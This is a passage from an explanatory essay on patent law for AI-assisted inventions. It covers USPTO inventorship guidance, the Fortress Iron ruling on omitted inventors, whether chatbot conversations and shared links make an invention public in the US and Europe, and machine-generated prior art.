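| Claim | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance, if she can learn features from the chatbot | 2025 guidance, if she must think of every feature herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The coating | Probably no inventor | She is the inventor | No inventor |
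| 2. The thickness range | She is probably the inventor | She is the inventor | No inventor, because the claim includes the coating |
| 3. The method of application | She is the inventor | She is the inventor | She is the inventor only if the claim does not require this coating |

Under the 2024 guidance, claim 1 resembles the first transaxle. The engineer presented a problem, chose one of the answers and tested it. Marisa also chose among a machine's results, but she and Naz then changed the compound. The office accepted that a successful experiment can sometimes be a significant contribution, so the engineer's best argument would have been that nobody could know whether the coating worked until she tried it.

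Claim 2 is closer to the redesigned transaxle, because she found the range through her own experiments. An examiner could still have objected that any competent engineer would have found it by routine testing. If that were true, her contribution might have been as insignificant as the choice of steel.

The aluminium casing is the closest comparison for claim 3. Ruth and Morgan remained inventors when the machine added a material to their design, and the engineer likewise had her method before the chatbot added a coating. Her case is somewhat weaker if the claim requires the coating, because aluminium was a conventional choice, whereas the coating may be the most important part of her invention.

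The last column of the table sets too strict a test for conception. Almost every invention includes parts that someone else thought of first. The inventor of a new bicycle brake doesn't need to have invented the cable, but she must have the cable in mind as part of the brake. If "conceived each claimed limitation" means only that she had each feature in mind as part of the invention, Baker Botts' advice is sound, and she can still have learned about a feature elsewhere.

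The 2024 guidance required the person to supply a significant part of the invention. The 2025 guidance requires her to have the whole invention in mind but does not specify how much of it must come from her. This standard is lower than the 2024 one on the adoption view and roughly the same on the origination view, under which the engineer gets much the same results as before. During examination, the standard is lower on either view, because examiners have less reason to ask what the AI system did.

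### Why courts can ignore both documents

The office's employees use the guidance to examine applications. Congress defines who is an inventor, and the courts interpret that definition. In 2024, the USPTO said that its guidance did not have the force of law. It said that examiners would continue to base rejections on the law itself, and that applicants could appeal those rejections to the courts. The 2025 guidance has no such disclaimer, but it has the same legal status because it is also only examination guidance.

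A court can therefore find that a claim has no human inventor even if an examiner followed the guidance correctly. According to Platt, judges will look carefully at whether a human conceived the invention, although the office will not. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* describes the change as a sign of a "pro-patent, pro-AI landscape", but advises applicants to show in the description that a human had a complete mental picture of the invention when they filed.

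No judge had endorsed or rejected the 2025 approach by mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relays an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The report still presents the 2025 guidance as the office's position. Squires has since issued other instructions, including a memorandum of 30 April 2026 that Rogitz discusses in *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (2026). But that memorandum deals with declarations about whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented, not with inventorship.

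The office could also change its position again. It replaced its first answer after twenty-one months, and a patent on an application the engineer files in 2026 could remain in force until 2046. Squire Patton Boggs has a relaxed reading of the 2025 guidance but still suggests keeping evidence of how inventors used AI in case someone later challenges the patent.

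## What happens to a patent whose human inventor is missing

If the patent office grants the battery engineer's patent, the chatbot's role may not come up until she sues a competitor. The competitor can argue that the patent names the wrong inventor, or that one of its claims has no human inventor. US law lets owners correct most mistakes in naming inventors after a patent has issued, but the procedure is designed for inventions that have a human inventor.

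### Which mistakes an owner can correct

A patent may omit someone who helped to conceive a claim. If a colleague had suggested the thickness range in claim 2, he would be an omitted inventor. A patent may also name someone who conceived nothing, such as a manager who only paid for the chatbot. If no human conceived the coating in claim 1, no list of inventors is correct for that claim.

Section 256 of the patent statute provides two ways to correct a patent that omits an inventor or names someone who isn't one. Everyone involved, including the patent's owners, can apply together to the patent office for a certificate with the correct names, though the office will not add a joint inventor this way without that person's signature. A court can also order the correction after "notice and hearing of all parties concerned". The error does not invalidate the patent if the owner can correct it in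 either way. In 2011 Congress removed the requirement that the error arose without deceptive intention.

Neither route helps with a claim that no human conceived. Removing the engineer's name would leave the claim without an inventor, and *Thaler v. Vidal* prevents the owner from adding the chatbot. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) concludes that in such a case there "would appear to be no permissible inventor to substitute". The owner could save the claim under section 256 only by finding another person who conceived the coating.

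### Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties

On 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent is invalid if it omits an inventor and the owner cannot correct the omission. The facts come from the trial court's 2024 order in *Fortress Iron L.P. v. Digger Specialties, Inc.*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana. Fortress Iron sells railings and fences. In March 2013 its owner, Matthew Sherstad, thought of a vertical cable railing that customers could buy as a preassembled panel, and an employee, Kevin Burt, sketched a design. A Chinese factory made prototypes while another Chinese company, Yoddex, managed quality control.

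The cables in Burt's design rotated when someone tightened them. Hua-Ping Huang of Yoddex suggested square end fittings in square openings to stop the rotation. His colleague Alfonso Lin suggested ways to strengthen the structure. Fortress adopted both men's ideas, but its two patents named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors.

Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in January 2021. During the lawsuit, Digger identified what Huang and Lin had contributed, and Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors. The patent office added Lin. Huang had left Yoddex in 2016 without saying where he was going, and Yoddex could not find him. Fortress could not add Huang through the patent office without his signature, so it asked the court to add him. The district judge refused in September 2024 because Huang had received no notice of the case. Since Fortress could not correct the inventorship,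 she held both patents invalid.

The Federal Circuit affirmed in an opinion by Judge Lourie, who had dissented in part in the AZT case. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* quotes much of his reasoning. Fortress argued that Huang was not a "party concerned" because being named could only benefit him. Lourie answered that nobody knew whether it would benefit him, and that the statute does not limit notice to people whose economic interests might suffer. He called notice and a hearing "a prerequisite to relief".

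Fortress also argued that a patent needs to name only one true inventor, because section 101 allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent. Lourie replied that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all." Finally, Fortress argued that in 2011 Congress had repealed section 102(f), which courts had usually relied on to invalidate patents that named the wrong inventors. But that provision only denied patents to people who had not invented anything. According to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Circuit Update (April 2026)* (2026), the court noted that judges had invalidated patents for omitting inventors even before section 102(f) existed.

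In *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, Fortress's lawyers, Storm and May (2026), objected that the ruling gives every inventor a "right not to be named". They argued that Huang's rights had belonged to Yoddex under Chinese law and that Yoddex had assigned them to Fortress. They said that if someone with no remaining interest can still block a correction, an inventor who moves to a competitor could destroy his old employer's patent by refusing to be named on it. This reads too much into the decision. The court required notice and a hearing, not consent, so a judge who heard Huang object could still find that he was an inventor and add him. Storm and May concede that the panel did not explicitly recognise such a right.

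A footnote in the petition also weakens any complaint that the rule was impossible to satisfy. After losing the appeal, Fortress searched for Huang again and found him. It asked the patent office to add his name to both patents, but the office had not yet granted the requests when the lawyers filed the petition on 4 May. The Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case, as Fed Circuit Blog's *Recent En Banc Activity* (2026) reported on 10 June.

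A successful correction can also come too late to help. The Federal Circuit's *Implicit, LLC v. Sonos, Inc.* (2026), decided three weeks before Fortress Iron, involved two patents under the old first-to-invent rules. Implicit added an inventor after the Patent Trial and Appeal Board had ruled against it, and sought to use the correction to argue that the invention predated the prior art. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2026), the court accepted that corrections apply retroactively but held that Implicit had forfeited the argument by waiting. The owner of an AI-assisted patent who names a different human only after losing may likewise be too late to benefit from the correction.

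### The defence that no human conceived the claim

Fortress Iron could have saved its patents by finding Huang sooner. Lawyers now expect accused infringers to look for claims that nobody could save in this way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The idea in the claim came from an AI model.
2. No natural person conceived it.
3. The statute grants patents only to inventors, who must be natural persons, so the claim has no inventor.
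4. Section 256 cannot correct this, because there is nobody to name.
5. The claim is therefore invalid, and perhaps the whole patent is too.

The second step does not follow from the first. On the adoption view, the engineer conceived the coating when she understood the chatbot's answer and chose it, so the defence fails here even if the chatbot supplied every detail. On the origination view, she had nothing left to conceive if the chatbot's answer was complete. *Thaler v. Vidal* does not help the competitor with this step because the court did not discuss conception (Foley & Lardner, 2022).

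A court might also decide that the engineer need not have conceived the whole invention. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the test as whether one or more natural persons made "a significant contribution to the invention's conception". If courts adopt that wording, the competitor would have to show that no person contributed significantly to the claim, which is harder than showing that the main idea came from a chatbot.

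Fortress Iron gives good support to the fifth step, that a claim is invalid if nobody can correct the error, although everyone in that case agreed that the railing had human inventors. Section 256 says that omitting inventors "or naming persons who are not inventors" does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct the error. The court inferred that an omission does invalidate the patent if the owner cannot correct it. The same inference should apply to naming people who are not inventors, because the same sentence covers both errors.

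Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* considers a broader version of the defence. If an AI system contributed enough to be a true joint inventor, every patent that doesn't name it is missing an inventor. The owner cannot add the system, so the patent is invalid even if humans did most of the work. The law firm argues that the danger to so many patents is a reason to treat AI as a tool rather than an inventor.

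The broader version fails because a machine cannot be an inventor under *Thaler v. Vidal*, so leaving a machine off a patent does not omit an inventor. The number of patents at risk may make judges reluctant to accept the defence, but it does not show that a human conceived any particular claim. The narrower version is the better argument for an accused infringer because it depends only on what the humans did.

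### Would the engineer lose the whole patent?

If a court takes the origination view and finds that nobody conceived the coating in claim 1, claims 2 and 3 would still survive unless the competitor had a separate case against them. Under section 282 of the statute, courts must presume each claim valid independently of the others, and under section 253, one invalid claim does not invalidate the rest.

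Fortress Iron lost both its patents entirely, but the reason does not apply to the engineer. A patent has one list of inventors for all its claims. The law firm Finnegan explains that joint inventors can apply together even if they did not all contribute to every claim. Someone who helped to conceive a single claim therefore belongs on the list, and leaving him out makes the list wrong for the whole patent. The district judge held the patents invalid without first asking which claims included Huang's square fittings.

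The engineer's patent lists only her as inventor. If she conceived claims 2 and 3 and no other human conceived anything, that list is correct. Claim 1 has no inventor, but that is a defect in the claim rather than the list, so it should not affect the rest of the patent. No court has decided this point, and a competitor would probably cite Fortress Iron to argue the opposite.

Claim 2 is less secure than claim 3 because it includes the coating as well as the thickness range. A court that required the inventor to think of every feature herself would reject claim 2 along with claim 1.

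She could still lose most of the patent's value if she lost claim 1. Competitors could use the coating if they chose a thickness outside her range and applied it in a different way. She could ask the patent office to reissue the patent with a narrower claim 1, but that claim would need a feature she had conceived, and claim 2 already has one. If every claim in a patent on the self-running laboratory's enzyme covered the same mutation, the owner would have no other claim to rely on. Crowell & Moring therefore advises applicants to make sure each claim reflects human invention.

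### What the competitor has to prove

A competitor who says that a patent omits an inventor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The district court took this rule from *Pannu v. Iolab*, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that the same standard applies to invalidity in general. It is higher than the usual civil standard, more likely than not, and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard made no difference in *Fortress Iron* because the owner agreed that Huang was an inventor.

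In a case about AI, the competitor would have to prove that no person had the idea before the model produced it. If the engineer testified that she had been thinking about such a coating for months, the competitor would have to persuade the court otherwise. A chat log might establish what she asked and what the model answered, but not what she was already thinking.

Two things make the competitor's task easier. First, the Supreme Court noted in *Microsoft v. i4i* that evidence may carry more weight if the patent office never considered it, and the office will rarely have considered how an applicant used a chatbot. Second, the high standard of proof applies only to facts. If both sides accept that the chatbot described the coating in full and that the engineer had not thought of it before, the remaining question is whether understanding the answer counts as conception. That is a question of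 law, so the burden of proof does not help her.

### When a false declaration makes a patent unenforceable

A competitor can also accuse the engineer of deceiving the patent office. Law Firm Alliance's *Patent 101* explains that the duty to disclose relevant information applies to everyone associated with filing and prosecuting the application, not just the inventor. If someone breaches this duty in order to deceive the office, which lawyers call inequitable conduct, a court can declare the patent unenforceable.

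The Federal Circuit set the current test for whether an applicant deceived the patent office in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011). The accuser must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the applicant withheld or misstated something material and specifically intended to deceive. Information is usually material only if the office would have refused a claim had it known the truth. Serious misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, counts as material without this proof. Intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence, so a plausible innocent explanation defeats the charge.

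The engineer's declaration would probably pass this test. Under section 115, she has to declare her belief that she is an original inventor, alone or with others, of "a claimed invention" in her application. If she conceived claim 2, that statement is true however a court rules on claim 1. Even if claim 1 were her only claim, she could honestly believe that understanding and choosing the chatbot's answer made her the inventor, because no court has ruled otherwise.

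The result would be different if the owner of the self-running laboratory knew that no employee had conceived the enzyme mutation, asked a scientist to sign as its inventor anyway, and had him write a backdated notebook entry. A court could easily find that the scientist had knowingly made a false declaration. If it held the patent unenforceable for that reason, the owner could not enforce any of its claims, including those a human did conceive, and could not cure the problem by correcting the names afterwards.

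The case is harder when the applicant did not disclose an AI system's contribution, and the answer may depend on when the office examined the application. Under the guidance in force from February 2024 to November 2025, applicants had to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. A competitor can plausibly argue that an examiner who had seen such evidence then would have refused the claim. This is much harder to prove under the present guidance, which contains no statement that accepting a machine's answer is insufficient for inventorship.

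### Why no court has ruled on the defence

As of early December 2026, no US court or appeal board is known to have ruled on the defence that no human conceived the claimed invention, but law firms expect it to arise. Venable's *The § 101 Reset for 2026* (2025) calls the requirement of human inventive effort "fertile ground for litigation challenges", and Crowell & Moring advise accused infringers to demand information about how the other side used AI.

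The lack of rulings is weak evidence of whether the defence would work. Examiners presume that the named inventors are correct, and applicants need not disclose how they got an idea unless that is material to patentability, so the published file will rarely mention a chatbot. Competitors also cannot raise the defence in inter partes review, the patent office's most used procedure for challenging granted patents, because it is limited to prior art in patents and printed publications. They usually have to wait for a lawsuit, in which they can demand documents and question the inventors under oath.

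Lawsuits of this kind come years after the invention. Huang made his suggestion in 2013, Fortress sued in 2021, and the Federal Circuit ruled in 2026. Chatbots only came into wide use at the end of 2022, so many patents on ideas from them are still too new to have reached trial.

### An admission in a computer science paper

Some people say openly that an idea came from AI. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported that month, in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention".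 They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

This is good scientific practice, but it would be a damaging admission in a patent case. If the three had applied for a patent on the method, an accused infringer could quote their words as evidence for the first step of the defence and, on the origination view, for most of the second. The three could answer that they had understood the algorithm and checked that it was correct. That helps on the adoption view but not on the origination view, because there checking a complete idea adds nothing to it. Their simplifications are more promising, because a claim limited to a simplified version might include something they had worked out themselves.

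Even if a human had thought of every step, a patent on this algorithm would also face the US rule against patenting abstract ideas, which include mathematical methods as such. In *Constellation Designs v. LG Electronics* (28 April 2026), according to Gibson Dunn, the Federal Circuit rejected claims to the general idea of optimising a broadcast signal's pattern for capacity but accepted claims to particular patterns. An applicant would probably have to claim a specific technical use of the spanning-tree algorithm, such as a way of routing data through a particular kind of network. If one of the three had devised that use, the claim might have a human inventor even though the algorithm came from a machine.

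## When a conversation with a chatbot makes an invention public

An inventor who can prove that she conceived an invention may still lose the patent if the invention was already public when she filed. The battery engineer put her problem to a chatbot six months before filing, and shared the conversation by link seven weeks after the chat. Whether she made the invention public depends on who could have found the conversation. American and European law set different thresholds, so the same chat can count as public under only one of them.

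### A thesis, a poster and a file on a server

A "printed publication" in American patent law need not be on paper. The USPTO's *2128 “Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024), a chapter of the manual for examiners, includes forum posts, videos and social media in the term. The document must have been publicly accessible, meaning that interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have located it with reasonable diligence. Nobody has to prove that any of them read it.

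A single copy of a document can be enough to make an invention public. In the Federal Circuit's *In re Hall* (1986), an examiner had rejected an American application because of a German doctoral thesis about an enzyme. Freiburg University's library received the thesis on 4 November 1977, and a library manager stated that, under its usual routine, readers could probably consult it by early December. That was more than a year before the application's filing date, too early for the American grace period. The court held that one catalogued thesis in one university library was accessible enough. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), it ruled the other way on student theses that a chemistry library had indexed by the student's name, on cards in a shoe box, because someone searching by subject would not have found them.

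A document can also be public without being catalogued. In the Federal Circuit's *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004), the inventors had pasted fourteen slides onto poster boards and displayed them for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists, then for less than a day at a university. In the slides, they reported that processing soy fibre twice made it better at lowering cholesterol. Visitors got no copies, but nobody told them not to take notes or photographs. The court considered how long the display lasted, how expert the audience was, whether the inventors could reasonably expect that nobody would copy it, and how easy it was to copy. It held that the poster was a printed publication, and the inventors got no patent.

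The closest case to a shared chat is the Federal Circuit's *SRI International, Inc. v. Internet Security Systems, Inc.* (2008). In August 1997 a researcher at SRI emailed a draft paper on detecting network intruders to the organiser of a conference. He also put a backup copy on SRI's open file server for seven days and gave its exact address in the email. The server had no index, and the file name, "ndss98.ps", revealed little about the paper's contents. The majority compared the paper to posters at "an unpublicized conference with no attendees" and sent the case back for more evidence. Judge Moore dissented because the researcher had repeatedly directed colleagues to that server for related papers, and anyone interested in the subject could have browsed from there to the draft.

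### In Europe, one listener can be the public

Under the European Patent Convention, prior art includes everything available to the public before the filing date, in any form and anywhere in the world. Information is public if it is available to even one person who has no duty to keep it secret. In *T 1553/06 (Public availability of documents on the World Wide Web/PHILIPS)* (2012), a board of appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) required a practical possibility of "direct and unambiguous access" for at least one such person. A web page reachable only by guessing an unpublished address is normally not public, unless the address is very easy to guess.

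The board also set out a test for pages that search engines can find. A page was public if, before the filing date, someone could have found it with keywords about its essential content and it stayed online long enough for a member of the public to reach it. A page that fails this test can still be public for another reason. Just Patent Law (2023) reports on T 3257/19, where an applicant relied on the test to exclude a document. The board in that case still counted the document, because someone had uploaded it to a public server of 3GPP, a standards body for mobile networks, well before the relevant date.

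*SRI* might have been decided differently under the European rule. The conference organiser had received the draft by email, and the call for papers did not mention confidentiality. A European board would have had to decide whether someone who receives a draft for review has an implied duty to keep it secret. If he had no such duty, the email alone would have made the paper public.

### Company accounts and consumer accounts

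A business account with confidentiality terms is the safest channel. Stites & Harbison's *Patent Risks of Using AI* describes Microsoft's policy of keeping prompts to its workplace Copilot inside a protected service, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not train models on business customers' data by default. In the United States, people in the battery field could not search such a provider's servers. In Europe, a provider with a contractual duty of secrecy is not a member of the public. The engineer still needs an agreement or an established policy, because the USPTO does not consider it enough merely to intend to keep a document confidential.

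She also has to check the details of the terms, which can vary by model. Stites & Harbison point out that Anthropic may store a conversation and train on it if a business user submits feedback about it. IPWatchdog's *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic kept prompts to its Fable and Mythos models for thirty days, even for companies that had negotiated no retention. Storing a prompt does not publish it, but a company that has promised a partner to leave no copies could be in breach.

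Lawyers disagree about consumer accounts, whose terms may let the provider train on what users write and let its staff read it. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, argue that a prompt may be a public disclosure:

1. The provider of a consumer chatbot has no duty to keep prompts secret, and it may train models on them.
2. A model trained on an inventor's prompt may give her idea to other users, whole or in reworded fragments.
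3. People in the field could then obtain the idea with reasonable diligence.
4. Submitting the prompt may therefore have made the invention public.

IPWatchdog takes the opposite view, that using AI is in itself no more a disclosure than using email. On this view, only the channel and its terms matter, and a provider does not publish a prompt by storing it or training on it. No court had settled the question when Golan and colleagues wrote in May 2026. Their argument treats three events as one, though each needs a separate answer: the engineer tells the provider her idea, the provider trains a model on her words, and the model's output reveals the idea to someone else.

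An engineer who describes an invention to a chatbot provider does not make it publicly accessible in the United States, even if the provider owes the engineer no secrecy, because outsiders still cannot find the prompt. Describing a coating to a software company is also different from using it, which distinguishes this situation from *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), a case Golan and colleagues cite. The Supreme Court held in that case that even one person's unrestricted use of an invention can be a public use.

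In Europe, the missing duty of secrecy is more dangerous, because an employee of the provider who can read the prompt and is free to talk about it could be the one member of the public that the rule requires. The engineer could cite the EPO's *T 0002/09 (Public availability of an e-mail transmitted via the Internet/PHILIPS)* (2012), in which the board held that sending an email over the internet did not by itself make its content public. Wolters Kluwer's *T2/09, European Patent Office (Appeals Court), 12 March 2012* adds that the email had passed through other companies' servers. The decision helps her only partly, because the sender and recipient of that email both had a duty of secrecy, whereas the chatbot's provider is itself the recipient of her prompt and has no such duty.

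Training on the prompt is weak evidence of disclosure in either system, because it adjusts the numbers inside a model and does not create a document that outsiders can look up. A chatbot's users also cannot ask it for a list of what other users have typed. Golan and colleagues infer that text inside a consumer AI system may be similarly accessible to the documents found by an AI tool the USPTO has tested, which finds the ten most relevant earlier documents for an application. The comparison fails because that tool returns documents from a collection.

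If the model gives the idea to another user, the idea may have become public. IPWatchdog argues that a single private exchange is not a public disclosure, because nobody else can find it. That is right for one stray answer in the United States. It is less convincing if the model gives the same complete answer to everyone who asks the natural question, since any interested engineer could then get the idea in a minute. US law also counts inventions that are "otherwise available to the public" as prior art. Under the examiners' manual, as reproduced in BlueIron IP's *§2152.02(e) Otherwise Available to the Public*, the test is whether the invention was available, regardless of how. In Europe, disclosure to one user who is free to share the answer could be enough, provided that the answer reveals the invention clearly. Whether machine-written text can be prior art at all is a separate question.

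The date of any disclosure is also in dispute. Golan and colleagues suggest it could be the day the inventor submits the prompt or the day another user receives the idea, though the second would be very hard to trace. *In re Hall* supports the later date. In that case, a student submitted his thesis in September 1977, but the court used December as the date because library users could probably consult it by then.

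The engineer's first prompt disclosed nothing that she later claimed, because it described only the shrinking separator. She would have taken a greater risk if she had pasted her thickness results into a consumer account in April and asked the chatbot to tidy them up.

### Why a trade secret is easier to lose

Suppose she had decided to keep the thickness range secret and use it only in her own factory. Trade secret law would protect her only if she had taken reasonable measures to keep it confidential. A court would therefore look at how carefully she guarded it, whereas in a patent case it would ask whether the public could have found the invention. Entering the range in a prompt that no outsider can find may therefore end her trade secret protection without affecting the patent.

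In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim by a woman who had developed her material with ChatGPT. According to Golan and colleagues, the court reasoned that she had voluntarily shared it with OpenAI without reasonable measures to protect it, and her appeal is pending. The same reasoning applies to patents, as Golan and colleagues think, but only in part, because sharing information with one company can show a lack of care without making the information accessible to the public. According to IPWatchdog, trade secret law has no grace period, so the owner often has no practical way to regain protection.

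### Shared links, search results and released datasets

Anyone who has a shared link can read the chat, but a long random address keeps other people out. If the engineer sends the link to one supplier, American law probably treats the chat like the draft on SRI's server. Her position is slightly better than SRI's, because a stranger could have browsed SRI's folders. In Europe, the supplier is a member of the public unless he has a duty of secrecy, so sending the link to him alone can be enough to make the invention public.

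Posting the link in an open forum for battery engineers would probably make the chat public in both systems. For posts on social media, the USPTO tells examiners to consider where the information appeared, who could see it, how long it stayed up and whether people could search for it.

Search engines can also make a shared chat public without any forum post. In the summer of 2025, Google and other search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link, and OpenAI then removed the setting that had allowed this. Such a chat would meet the EPO's test if a search for keywords about the invention could find it and it stayed online long enough. Taking the chat down afterwards would not make the invention new again.

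American courts treat indexing as one factor among several. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), the Federal Circuit held that a technical report on a website was not accessible, because visitors could list reports only by author or year and the keyword search was unreliable. A&O Shearman's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Finding That Article Is Not A Printed Publication* notes that the decision did not discuss whether a search engine such as Google had indexed the report. A working search by subject would remove the problem the court identified, so there is a much stronger case that a chat in Google's results is accessible. The challenger still has to prove the date. If the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a copy, the USPTO accepts the archive's time stamp unless the applicant disproves it.

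Some chat services deliberately publish conversations. On the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, users voted for the better of two anonymous models' answers, under terms that let the operator release what users wrote. IPWatchdog reports that the operator then published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of about a million real conversations that people can download from public repositories. The article treats this as the clearest case of a chat becoming public.

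For Europe that is very likely correct, because anyone can download the file and search it for "separator". It is less certain in the United States, where a competitor would have to show that a battery engineer using reasonable diligence would have found one conversation among a million, in a collection that AI researchers assembled to study chatbots. The court in *Acceleration Bay* thought skimming hundreds of titles was too much to expect. But anyone who downloads the dataset can search its full text, and a competitor could also argue that the operator distributed it so widely that finding aids hardly matter.

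### What the link of 20 April does to her applications

The American grace period, in section 102(b), gives an inventor one year to file after she, or someone who got the subject matter from her, discloses it. The engineer shared her chat on 20 April 2026, so she had until 20 April 2027 and met that deadline by filing on 1 September.

A further exception covers other people's disclosures and applications. If the inventor publicly disclosed the same matter first, a rival's later application is not prior art against her for that matter. The engineer published on 20 April and the rival filed on 1 June, so her link can disqualify his application as prior art. Her earlier tests and notes could not do this, because the exception depends on the date of her public disclosure.

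Europe has no general grace period, only narrow exceptions for evident abuse against the applicant and for certain international exhibitions. Neither exception covers an engineer who shares her own chat.

The table assumes that the shared chat described the coating but not her thickness range or method of applying it. It also assumes that the rival's patent application describes the coating, covers both territories and is later made public.

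| Who received the link | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of an open battery forum | Her disclosure is public, does not count against her and removes the rival's application as to the coating | Her own chat destroys the novelty of claim 1 |
| One supplier with no duty of secrecy | Her disclosure is probably not public, so the rival's application defeats claim 1 | Her own chat destroys the novelty of claim 1 |
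| One colleague with a duty of secrecy | Her disclosure is not public, so the rival's application defeats claim 1 | The rival's application destroys the novelty of claim 1 |

Sending the link to the supplier is the worst choice, because the disclosure is too private to qualify for the American exception but public enough to harm her in Europe. The Federal Circuit read that exception strictly in *Sanho v. Kaijet* (2024), holding that an inventor's private sale of a product was not a public disclosure of the invention.

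In the United States she therefore has to argue that her own chat was easy to find, and she may be the only person who can prove it. According to the patent firm V.O., the European board in T 1553/06 wanted to keep authors from relying at will on "hidden publications" that only they could prove had been accessible.

The American exception covers only what she disclosed. In an example from the USPTO's 2013 guidelines, an inventor discloses elements A, B and C, and someone else later discloses A, B, C and D. Only D remains prior art. If the rival's application also describes a thickness inside her range, that part can still defeat claim 2, even though she had found the range by 10 April. If her shared chat had included the range, the exception would have covered it too, but she would have lost claim 2 in Europe.

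Even if the chat doesn't mention the range, a public link to it weakens claim 2 in Europe, because she must then show that choosing this thickness for a known coating involved an inventive step. The rival's application would do less damage because it was still secret when she filed, and under European law, such applications count only in judging novelty.

The engineer could have avoided all of this by filing on 19 April. Golan and colleagues recommend filing a provisional application (an inexpensive first filing that secures a date) even earlier, before brainstorming with AI. But on 3 March she had only her method of application to put in it.

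### Does the exception help if she did not invent the coating?

Both American exceptions depend on a disclosure by the inventor or by someone who got the matter from the inventor. On the adoption view, the engineer invented the coating and can rely on the exceptions for claim 1. On the origination view, if the chatbot's suggestion was detailed, the coating has no inventor whose disclosure could qualify. That makes little difference to claim 1, which would fail anyway for lack of an inventor.

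It could matter a great deal for claim 2. She invented the thickness range and also shared the chat. Read literally, the exceptions apply, because the inventor of claim 2 made the disclosure. A competitor would argue that the exceptions exist to let inventors publish their own work, and that she did not invent the coating. If a court agreed, her forum post and the rival's application would both be prior art against claim 2, and she would have to show that her range was not obvious for a coating that was already known.

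Relying on the exception also has a practical drawback. To remove the rival's application as prior art during examination, she must submit a declaration and, if she disclosed the matter in a printed publication, a copy of that publication. Here she would be submitting the chat, which shows the coating at number 17 on the chatbot's list. That would put evidence of the chatbot's role in front of an examiner who would otherwise have had no reason to ask about AI.

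The rival does not benefit if she loses claim 1. The forum post was public on 20 April, so it is prior art against the application he filed on 1 June, whoever invented the coating. He cannot claim an inventor's exception because the post did not come from him. On the origination view, neither of them could then patent the coating in the United States or Europe.

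## Machine-written text as prior art

The engineer's forum post can block her rival's patent only if text written by a chatbot counts as prior art. In her case, a person at least read the answer and chose to publish it. Some projects publish millions of machine-written descriptions of inventions that no one thought up or read, to stop other people from patenting them. US patent law has no rule against treating such text as prior art. Whether it blocks a patent depends mainly on whether people in the field could have found it and whether it contains enough detail for them to make the invention.

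### Publishing inventions in bulk

Alexander Reben's website All Prior Art has been online since at least 2016. Its software recombines text from US patents and published applications and posts the results. Villasenor reports in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* that the site's stated aim is to publish "all possible new prior art". Most of the output will be nonsense, by the site's own account, but publishing it costs almost nothing, so a few useful results are enough to justify the project.

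*The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021) reproduces a sample of the site's output that begins with a wearable device with a battery in its strap and ends with instructions for crimping the edges of a battery case. In one volume, a piston assembly appears next to an input display and a process for cleaning diesel exhaust. A company called Cloem sells a similar service to businesses. It turns the wording of existing patent claims into thousands of variants, which a customer can publish to keep competitors from patenting improvements.

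Companies were publishing to block patents long before anyone used software to generate the text. IBM and Xerox ran technical journals partly for that purpose, and granted patents have cited such publications more than fifty thousand times. Those journals described things engineers had worked on, whereas the software behind All Prior Art and Cloem only rearranged words using grammar rules and technical dictionaries. Current language models can write a coherent description of a coating and explain why it might work, so a similar project today would produce far less text that is obviously nonsense.

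Each slot added to a template multiplies the number of possible descriptions. The template "a separator coated with [material] in [binder], applied by [method] at [thickness] and cured at [temperature]" has five slots. With 100 terms for each slot, it produces 100⁵, or ten billion, sentences. A sixth slot with 100 terms raises the total to a trillion. Someone reading one sentence a second, day and night, would need about 317 years to read the first ten billion. Storing those ten billion is easier. At 200 characters each, they would take up two terabytes, and Villasenor found a cloud service offering roughly that much space for about $460 a month in late 2023.

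Villasenor also describes a way to profit from bulk publication. A company publishes a huge database about its field, which starts the one-year American grace period. It then uses AI to search the database for anything valuable and files patent applications on what it finds, while the database blocks everyone else from patenting the same things. But the grace period protects disclosures that come from the inventor, and nobody had conceived any of these inventions on the day of publication, so a court could treat the database as prior art against the company too.

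### Does it matter that no person wrote it?

Under Section 102 of the US patent statute, prior art includes inventions "described in a printed publication," with no condition on who wrote the description. *Thaler v. Vidal* does not add one, because the definition it relied on covers inventors, not authors. The European definition of prior art has no such condition either.

Villasenor nevertheless argues that bulk machine output should not count:

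1. Patent law judges inventions against what the skilled person is presumed to know.
2. The skilled person is an imagined human being, whose knowledge stands for what people in the field know.
3. There is no evidence that anyone has understood the contents of a bulk database.
4. Those contents are therefore not part of human knowledge and should not be prior art.

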